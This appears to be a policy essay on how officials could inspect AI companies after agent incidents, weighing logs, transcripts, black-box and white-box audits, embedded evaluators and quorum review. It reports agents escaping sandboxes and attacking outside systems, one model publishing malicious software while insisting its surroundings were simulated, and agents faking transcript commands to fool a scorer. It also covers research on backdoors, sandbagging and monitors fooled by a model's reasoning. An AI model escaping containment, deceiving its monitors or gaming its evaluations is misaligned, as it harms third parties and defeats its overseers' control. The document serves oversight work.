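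Late or partial preservation can therefore mislead, but preserving everything keeps private conversations that the company would otherwise have deleted. A preservation order should name the systems and dates it covers and say when the company may delete the copies. In the water example, the order could cover the nights of the two intrusions and a few days before them, and it has to reach the company before the 30-day deletion removes those records.

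### Documents and staff interviews

Reading documents doesn't intrude on users, and can save an inspector days of repeating the company's tests. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that before releasing a model, companies write a structured argument that it poses no unacceptable threat to national security, and then report any event that weakens a claim in that argument. An inspector could start with the claim that the event weakened.

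However, test results cover only what the company thought to test. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises built by an outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not revealed the risk of misconduct this severe. An inspector who read only those results would have found them reassuring, because the company had never run an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no permitted solution.

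Documents also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model, the software around it or the way people use it. The inspector needs to match each document to the version that was running at the time in question.

In an interview, a company engineer may be able to explain in ten minutes how to trace an outgoing connection to a customer, which could take an outsider a day to work out. Interviews can also expose trade secrets in passing and put employees who have promised confidentiality in a difficult position. Anthropic addressed the confidentiality problem by letting its staff share confidential information with METR, which is investigating the four incidents.

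Employees may also be sincerely wrong. Before the incidents came to light, an Anthropic engineer would probably have told an inspector that the exercises had no connection to the internet. An inspector can reduce this risk by asking employees how they know something and having them show the record or run a quick test. The inspector should interview them separately where possible, since a group with a lawyer present tends to settle on one version of events.

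### Searching selected logs

In many emergencies, the logs are the first place an inspector can find the answer. Searching for one network address over two nights might take an hour, but the search gets much bigger when the inspector doesn't know where to look. After its July incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 past transcripts containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

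An honest search can still miss incidents, as Anthropic's first one did. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, and Anthropic reported three incidents on July 30. The AI agent it relied on for the search had missed a set of transcripts in which a model also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR, and one contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

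Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check on the wider search. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four 1 time in 16 (0.5<sup>4</sup>). Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

An AI system that reads logs can be fooled by what it reads. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the worst of the incidents, in which Mythos 5 published malicious software. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this. An inspector is safer searching the logs for destinations, times and commands, which don't depend on the agent's own account.

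### Black-box queries

Black-box queries are good for testing whether a system will repeat behaviour already observed, but much worse for showing that it has no hidden fault. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. This is some evidence of good behaviour in those scenarios, but a narrow fault may not appear in any scenario a tester thinks of.

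Lamerton and Roger trained a fault of that kind into three sizes of an open model, Qwen 2.5. The models learned to encourage users to commit extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that would help that politician. In new conversations, they did this about 70% of the time when the user held such views and almost never otherwise. The researchers then tried five questioning techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the start of its answer for it. They varied how much the tester knew, and collected 30 replies for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge.

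Testers who did not know which politician a model favoured found nothing in 1,800 replies from the three models and a fourth with simpler training. Even the testers who knew the triggering condition, who asked a third of the questions, found nothing. When testers knew the politician, the best technique worked 17% of the time.

These results may be too pessimistic for an emergency, because inspectors can learn much from an incident that a routine auditor would not know. In the water example, they know the target, the method and roughly what the agent was doing. Lamerton and Roger also ran an automated auditor that was given both the politician and the condition, and it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But the smallest of the untrained models produced similar-looking replies in 70% of its conversations. An inspector who recreates an incident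 should therefore run the same test on an ordinary model, because any model might behave badly under that much prompting.

### Reading transcripts on the operator's premises

A full transcript is the best evidence of whether a person ordered an attack, but it is also the most intrusive for the customer, so an inspector should normally read it at the company and copy only the relevant lines. A single transcript can be long. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the run with the malicious software contained 1,881 actions.

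Anthropic misread that transcript at first. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that the internet around them was simulated. It later said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. To check, it showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of them came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that it was seeing real systems after only about 1% of its actions.

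Staff can also replay a saved transcript from a chosen moment, changing what the model sees and letting it continue. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the software to PyPI, a public library of code. When Anthropic added signs that the target was real, the model said it might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. It stopped uploading by the original route only when a line stated unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet. In 22% of the replays with that line, it looked for a simulated place to upload instead.

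Replays can be useful on the first night because they test a remedy. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. This suggests that a single warning at the start of each session would not protect a water utility. The figures are imperfect because a replay begins partway through misconduct, which may itself push the model to continue.

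Inspectors can also stop a replay and question the model, but its answers vary with the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in one set of questions, and 27% of the time when told its answer was a private note its operators wouldn't read.

### White-box tests

In the largest comparisons so far, white-box tests have often not found much more than black-box tests. They should find much more, because they expose a company's most valuable property.

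Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
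| Chat plus the three best black-box tools, tried one at a time | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat plus honesty steering, a white-box tool | 22.3% |

The best black-box tools used a second AI system to write many varied prompts for the investigator. Honesty steering pushes the model's internal activity in a direction that researchers associate with honest answers. Models steered this way often admitted to misconduct they were not guilty of, so the investigator wasted time on false leads. On one easier group of models, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

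Part of the problem was the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025 that often failed to use good evidence when a tool provided it. A current model would probably do better with the same tools.

Planted faults may also be a poor guide to real ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, audited 163 models with a planted medical bias related to the patient's race, sex or age. All three of their white-box tools helped uncover the racial bias, but steering made the age bias harder to find. The amount the tools revealed also varied with how much of the original model's ability survived the planting. Nobody yet knows which way of planting a fault best imitates one that arises by accident.

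AISI's auditing game on sandbagging was harder still. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but the distracting habits also triggered them. The team classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

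White-box access permits more kinds of test, as Casper and colleagues argued, but an emergency inspector needs a test that people can interpret within a day. Ortega would give government investigators some white-box access mainly to speed up their black-box work, because no tool can reliably extract the reasons for a model's output. Even with complete access to its own models, Anthropic found only weak evidence in Mythos 5's internals that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic said it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, despite their faults, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

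### Retraining and training data

In the second phase of the sandbagging game, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to bring both sandbagging models up to full performance. But this kind of training sometimes improved harmless models too, so the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than the 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

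Retraining is therefore better at showing what a model can do than at showing that it was hiding the ability. If a company concludes from its tests that its model can't attack pump controllers, but an incident suggests it can, a short retraining experiment could produce a better measurement within days. But the evidence comes from only two sandbagging models, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock.

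Retraining also creates a new copy of the model that may be more dangerous than the original. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safeguards. The altered copy should stay on the company's isolated machines, and the inspector should watch the company delete it.

Training data can show that someone planted a behaviour on purpose. Lamerton and Roger mixed harmful conversations into ordinary ones, sampled 100 at random and had an AI system rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, the system gave its top rating to seven conversations, five of which were harmful. When about 3% was harmful, it gave the top rating to three, one of which was harmful. A random sample of 100 would contain about 12 harmful conversations in the first case and three in the second, so the system probably missed more than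 half in each. The conversations it did find are still enough to start an investigation, and the result is far better than the researchers got by questioning the models. A cleverer attacker might use data that looks innocent to any reader.

The experiment used a small set of data from the last stage of training, but a frontier model's complete training history is enormous, and searching it may not produce an answer. Anthropic searched for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its production models and training data, going back to the Claude 4 series, and found no single root cause, so an inspector working overnight is unlikely to do better.

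### Safeguards and what they leave to trust

Several arrangements let an inspector get an answer without taking away the underlying material, but each leaves something the inspector has to trust or check.

In an on-site review, the inspector takes away only agreed notes. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, since its roughly 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, visit nuclear sites. Chemical weapons inspectors work under a similar arrangement called managed access. The company could still show inspectors an incomplete set of files, so they need outside evidence to check the files against, such as the water utilities' own network records.

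Filtering removes material before the inspector sees it. The company might remove the text of conversations, replace customers' names with codes, and hand over only times, network addresses and commands. It would reveal the name behind a code only for a session that matched the attack. The inspector has to trust whoever wrote the filter. Anthropic's first search missed an incident even though nobody was trying to hide anything, so an inspector should see the filter's rules and visit the company's premises to check a random sample of what it removed.

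An isolated computing environment keeps the model on the company's machines while the inspector's tests run there. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors write and debug their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them for the company to run on the real model, so the weights never leave. The results can still leak secrets. Casper and colleagues point out that some combinations of weights and internal activity might let someone reconstruct the model, and propose a process for settling a company's objections to particular requests.

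The inspector also has to trust that the company ran the tests on the right model. Recording a digital fingerprint of the weights file on the first night would reveal any later substitution, though it can't prove that this file was the one running during the attack. A supposedly isolated test environment may also have internet access. AISI kept the agents out of the institute's other systems but deliberately left the internet open to them, and Anthropic mistakenly believed that its exercises were offline. Someone should try to reach the internet from inside the environment before loading anything sensitive.

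In the most private arrangement, the inspector asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether any session contacted a certain address, and the company returns only the answer. Even these questions need a limit, because twenty well-chosen ones can pick out one account from about a million (2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576). A list of questions agreed in advance and logged by both sides prevents a series of harmless-looking queries from becoming a search of one person's activity.

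A short answer is also easy to fake. To test for this, the inspector can open an ordinary account, have an agent contact a harmless address, and include that address in the search without saying which one it is. If the search misses it, either the logs or the search must be incomplete. This catches mistakes and crude concealment, but a company could still pass the test by removing only the records of the account it wants to hide. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits and say that auditors can rule out serious deception only at the highest, which is not yet feasible. Inspectors working in a single night will have to accept some risk of being deceived.

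### When to move to a more invasive form

If officials always had to start with the least invasive form of inspection and work up, they could spend the available time on inspections that had no chance of finding the danger. A clean result from one of these inspections would also give people false reassurance.

Suppose an official thinks that there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden fault. A test finds such faults with probability d and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability of a fault is

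P(fault | clean) = 0.2 × (1 − d) / (0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8)

If d is 58%, the rate for the best black-box tool in AuditBench, the probability falls to about 9.5%. If d is 35.5%, the rate for ordinary chat, it falls to about 14%. It stays at 20% if the technique can't find the fault at all, as seemed true of Lamerton and Roger's when testers didn't know the politician. In that case the inspection takes time and intrudes on the company without producing any information.

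"Least invasive" therefore has to mean the least invasive of the forms that can answer the question in time. This requirement applies to invasive forms too, so officials can't justify taking the weights just by claiming that nothing else is good enough. An official who wants the weights tonight has to explain what inspecting them would reveal by morning. In most emergencies nobody could, because on present evidence white-box tests often do no better than good black-box ones, and they take longer.

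A workable rule for moving from one form to the next would be:

1. Preserve the evidence that every later form might need.
2. Write down the question and the decision that depends on the answer.
3. Choose the least invasive form whose result would differ depending on the answer, and which can finish before the deadline.
4. Try it on a case where the answer is already known, if there is one.
5. Stop if it answers the question. Move on only if the result is inconclusive, the known case fails or the operator blocks the inspection.

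Naming the decision keeps the question narrow. "Is this model safe?" could justify looking at anything, but "which account should the company suspend?" limits the inspection to what that decision requires. The last step also stops an official from treating a clean result as a reason to dig deeper. If a search found the known case and nothing else, the official has an answer, even if it may be unwelcome.

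The operator can propose a less invasive inspection, but it should have to show that its alternative meets the same conditions. It can also agree to a temporary restriction, such as blocking its agents from all industrial control systems for three days, which would extend the deadline and make slower, less invasive methods possible. An operator that wants to protect its secrets may prefer this to a long argument about access.

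Trying the forms of inspection one by one can take too long, even when each choice is sensible. An official with 12 hours to act should send a cleared engineer to the company while the log search is still running, and can call the engineer back if the search succeeds.

### Applying the rule to the water utilities

On the night of the second intrusion, both utilities disconnect their control interfaces from the office network. The company blocks its agents from contacting either utility, copies its logs and records which model version is running. The inspector now has as long as the utilities can operate the pumps by hand, perhaps a few days, rather than only until the next correct password is entered. Other utilities may still be at risk, so the inspector wants an answer that night.

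The inspector needs to find out which accounts contacted the two networks, to inform the decision about which to suspend. Company documents and black-box queries can't show this, so the inspector skips both. In a short call, the engineer on duty identifies the logs that link outgoing traffic to customers. The company then searches those logs for the utilities' addresses and several others, including one that the inspector's own test agent has just contacted. It gives the inspector only account codes and times.

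Suppose the search finds the test agent and one customer's account. The company suspends the account, and the inspector goes to the company's office to read that customer's sessions from the two nights. If the customer typed an order to attack the utilities, the matter goes to the police and the inspection ends without anyone having looked at the weights or at any other customer's conversations.

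If the customer asked for something innocent, the transcript should show what the agent read before it changed course. An instruction hidden in a web page would explain the attack, and the company could block the page and search for other sessions that had opened it. If there is no such instruction, or if the search turned up a dozen unrelated customers, the model itself comes under suspicion. The company then needs to find out whether other agents will do the same and what would stop them. That night, it can begin replays and black-box tests that recreate the task, with a different model for comparison, while extending its block to every water utility it can identify.

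Finding out why the model behaved this way could take weeks of white-box tests and work on the training data. As long as the block holds, that work isn't urgent and can go through ordinary procedure, with time for the company to object. If the block can't hold, the company should probably suspend the agents' access to outside networks, because examining the weights is unlikely to produce an answer in time.

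If the search finds only the test agent, the utilities' records may be wrong, or the attacker may have disguised the traffic to look like the company's. The inspector should then go back to the utilities and their internet providers before asking the company for more. If the search misses even the test agent, the inspector has good reason to go to the company's offices that night and watch its engineers rerun the search on the raw logs.

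## The outside investigation at OpenAI in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers inspect its records of an attack in which its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The attack was over by then and OpenAI had agreed to the visit, so the case is more useful for learning what inspectors can find than how they can get access.

### How the attack came to light

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Tens of thousands of agents took the test. OpenAI meant to isolate each of them from the open internet and from the others, but some got out. According to OpenAI's technical report, these agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories between July 11 and 13.

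Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that it contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face locked out the last of the agents on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

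On July 19 a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's internal systems. The next day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Attribution therefore took seven days from the lockout and four from the announcement, which is probably where Perez's figure of four days comes from.

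### The terms of the inspection

OpenAI asked for the outside investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On July 29 it agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety research organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes those terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist.

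| Term | What OpenAI and the investigators agreed or did |
|---|---|
| Time on the premises | Six days over three visits, from July 29 to August 16 |
| Period in scope | June 26 to July 13, with almost all the evidence from July 7 onwards |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had made |
| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers, in some depth |
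| Payment | None, but about $400,000 of free computing credits |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything non-public, except the general scope and terms |

The investigators had to determine which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

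The original plan was for a single two-day visit, which would have produced a much poorer report. On the first two visits the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way is likely to miss agents that helped prepare the attack or took no part in it. After the investigators complained of gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule meant to include every agent that had used the message board. They then learned that a name that kept appearing in the messages, which they had thought referred to a phase of some project, belonged to an agent that was organising much of the work.

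The investigators tested the new set of transcripts by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. If OpenAI had left out a tenth of that activity, about ten of the 100 messages would have had no match. Any inspector with two records of the same events can run this check. It is good for finding accidental gaps, but it was weaker against deliberate concealment here because both records came from OpenAI.

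### What the investigators established

About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents broke into Hugging Face largely to get past a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be solved in the permitted way, and many of the agents had been given one of those. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They hoped that files at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, and went ahead with the attack even though they recognised that it was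 outside their task.

Most of the attack ended at about 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspected that an outside process had killed them, but did not know which one. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, so the attack may have been cut short by luck.

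### Records that could not be trusted

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, the agents had faked commands, so the record showed one command while the machine ran another. The agents were practising ways to fool the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes, but acknowledged that they might have missed better ones. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing.

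The agents falsified commands but showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, where they often discussed the deception openly. This complicates the usual advice to trust an agent's recorded commands over its reasoning. An inspector should therefore compare the commands with a record on a machine the agent can't reach, such as the victim's server.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) quotes Greenblatt half-jokingly calling the exercise a "slop-vestigation". The investigators' agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about.

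The analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They also thought they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. A partial remedy would be to give a sample of the same transcripts to an unrelated model with downloadable weights, which could run on OpenAI's machines so that nothing confidential had to leave.

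### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on August 26, the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. The two reports agree on the two models, the message board and the main dates. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, but OpenAI had drawn on their work, so the reports are not fully independent on these points.

OpenAI and the investigators differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. The investigators thought that learning about the scorer mattered more to the agents than finding solutions. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them. The two accounts also differ on a minor point, the number of stolen logins. The investigators describe an agent finding two that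 worked on July 10, while OpenAI puts the number at 14.

OpenAI's report contains the most damaging facts. In late May, one of the company's teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

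The June alarm occurred during the period under investigation, but it was outside the investigation's scope because the investigators could not examine OpenAI's own response. The public knows about the alarm because OpenAI chose to publish it. The investigation period also excluded July 19, when agents gained extensive control over part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting the company's lawyers, and its work is not a substitute for an independent report.

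### Who set the terms

Critics objected that OpenAI, the company under investigation, had decided what the investigators could examine. Axios pointed out that the investigators concentrated on one week in July, although OpenAI had seen signs of trouble in May. A commenter on the copy of the report posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a US air crash.

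Later reporting gave the critics some support. According to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, Reuters reported on September 9 that six other groups of investigators had found more extensive activity than OpenAI had disclosed, involving more than ten previously undisclosed websites. This is consistent with the August findings, because METR and Redwood had warned that agents also communicated in places their records didn't cover. But it suggests that the agreed scope was too small for the incident.

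In OpenAI's defence, it twice invited the investigators back with better data, and it handed over unredacted transcripts that no outsider could have demanded. It said it redacted the published report to protect intellectual property. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators had secured the right to say at the start of their report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. They wrote that, apart from the redactions they had marked, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

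In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues disclose that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. These concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They call the investigation an excellent precedent.

The investigation is a good precedent for access to evidence but a poor one for independence. The report is too critical to be a whitewash, and the investigators themselves disclosed most of the reasons to doubt it. But OpenAI had no legal duty to admit anyone, so the investigators had to accept the scope it set or stay out, and they had to consider whether they would be invited back as they wrote the report.

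### What a root-cause investigation needs

Before the August report, METR had published a proposal, summarised by The Decoder, that described the kind of investigation it would have preferred. METR had documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions. It wanted companies to log all such incidents and let outsiders lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones.

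| Access METR asked for | What it is for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Running every model involved | Reproducing the behaviour in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Reconstructing what happened | About 1,300 transcripts, with gaps |
| Staff interviews | Context that the records lack | Nine researchers |
| AI searches of the training data | Counting similar incidents during training | Training was out of scope |
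| Retraining without part of the data | Testing whether that part caused the behaviour | Training was out of scope |

Being able to run the model matters because a transcript alone can lead investigators to the wrong diagnosis. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, was told to use only one tool. When that tool broke, the model used something else, which looked like deliberate disobedience. Rerunning the model with instructions for what to do if the tool failed made the behaviour disappear, so the original wording was probably at fault.

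At OpenAI, nobody could do this for the model behind most of the attack. The company had stopped running it on July 25, four days before the investigators arrived, and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Stopping the model was a reasonable way to protect the public, and OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage. But a halt like this should include a way for investigators to run the model later on isolated machines, so that the public can still find out what went wrong.

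METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a quicker, narrower one first to establish the basic facts. Finding the root cause becomes urgent when the company wants to switch the system back on.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators a standing role inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made OpenAI's pledge on September 12 and spoke of "employee-like access".

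Within weeks OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact for METR. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the next employee an inspector wants to interview has reason to be careful. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three warned of this effect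 on their former colleagues.

Anthropic's arrangement went further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15 that six METR staff had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies were seeking significant control over publication, so Anthropic seems to have conceded some of what it wanted.

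OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, all of them for limited pilots. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, goes through the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks.
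- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company.
- Goodfire will study the internal activity of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can prove it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined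 to confirm something.

OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It has also agreed not to withhold data merely because the data is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. These projects are useful, but they give assessors much less access than an employee has, and they will end within months unless OpenAI renews them.

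### The auditors promised under the Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) added a broader but vaguer promise. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed it on September 29. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether it all works, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The Accord created no legal requirement. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method.

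On December 3 the companies agreed to hire the auditor by December 31, to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, and to aim to hold the first board review by that same day. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired in December may also have no agreed standard to audit against until the end of January, and each company will then be checked against its own standards.

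OpenAI says its four pilots support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a few narrow research projects can count as the external audit, the third layer may add little at companies that already have such projects. It could matter more at Nvidia or SpaceX if they have had less outside scrutiny.

### Whether a standing presence replaces emergency entry

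Evaluators who already work in the building would save time. OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood nine days after linking its agents to Hugging Face, and another 17 days passed before the investigators began work on the fuller set of transcripts. Evaluators who already had laptops, confidentiality agreements and some idea of where the logs were could have begun on July 20. They might also have prevented the attack. OpenAI's responders saw enough on June 27 to connect the alarm to the test, and an outsider with less interest in finishing the run might have pressed them to stop it.

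But that outsider would have had to hear about the alarm. Someone confined to one training run and a list of approved colleagues, without access to internal messages, probably wouldn't have. METR's team at Anthropic has a better chance of hearing about one, because it can report on incidents and Anthropic encourages staff to talk to it. But the team has only six people, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with paperwork. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

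Embedded evaluators are also much less able to investigate an attack by a customer than an accident inside the laboratory, such as the one at OpenAI. On the terms METR has at Anthropic, they couldn't identify the attacker's account in the water example, because they have no access to customer data.

Embedded evaluators therefore reduce the need for emergency entry at a few companies and for some kinds of danger, for as long as the company wants them there. They could also lead to more emergency inspections, since they will notice problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Embedded evaluation and emergency inspection would work best together if the evaluators' contract included an emergency clause. On a credible signal, the evaluators could immediately preserve records outside their normal scope, and an official with legal authority could then decide whether they or someone else should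 open those records.

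## Review by an independent quorum

Evaluators inside an AI company might preserve the records of an emergency, but other people have to decide whether to open them. Under quorum review, an inspection goes ahead only if a set number of independent reviewers agree to it. "Quorum" here means the number who must vote yes, rather than the usual meaning of the number who must attend a meeting.

A single official can act faster than a quorum, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did against Anthropic's models in June. But the outcome then depends on one person's judgement and motives, and people still disagree about Lutnick's. A court warrant requires approval from an independent judge, but the judge usually hears only the government's side, and few judges could tell whether a jailbreak exposes a dangerous ability or one that any small model has. An advisory panel may have the expertise, but the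 official can ignore it. With a quorum, the official can't inspect without the experts' votes.

A quorum can work alongside a judge, with the reviewers assessing the technical evidence and the judge deciding whether the order is lawful. In the most urgent cases, the judge can rule after the inspection.

### What independence requires

The closest thing to such a body for AI is the European Union's scientific panel, whose 60 experts help enforce the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's rules, which are a useful test of what independence requires.

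Reviewers shouldn't have a stake in the operator or in a rival. A competitor's employee could vote to open a company's logs just to cause it trouble. The EU rules bar experts from any employment or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. Experts must also publish their interests, including relevant interests of close family members. On its face, the bar covers an expert's own contracts but not their employer's. The European Commission lists Hjalmar Wijk among these experts. Wijk works for METR, which has staff inside Anthropic and depends on good relations with AI companies. That interest should be declared, but it doesn't prove bias, and a rule strict enough to exclude Wijk would also exclude many of the people who understand these incidents best.

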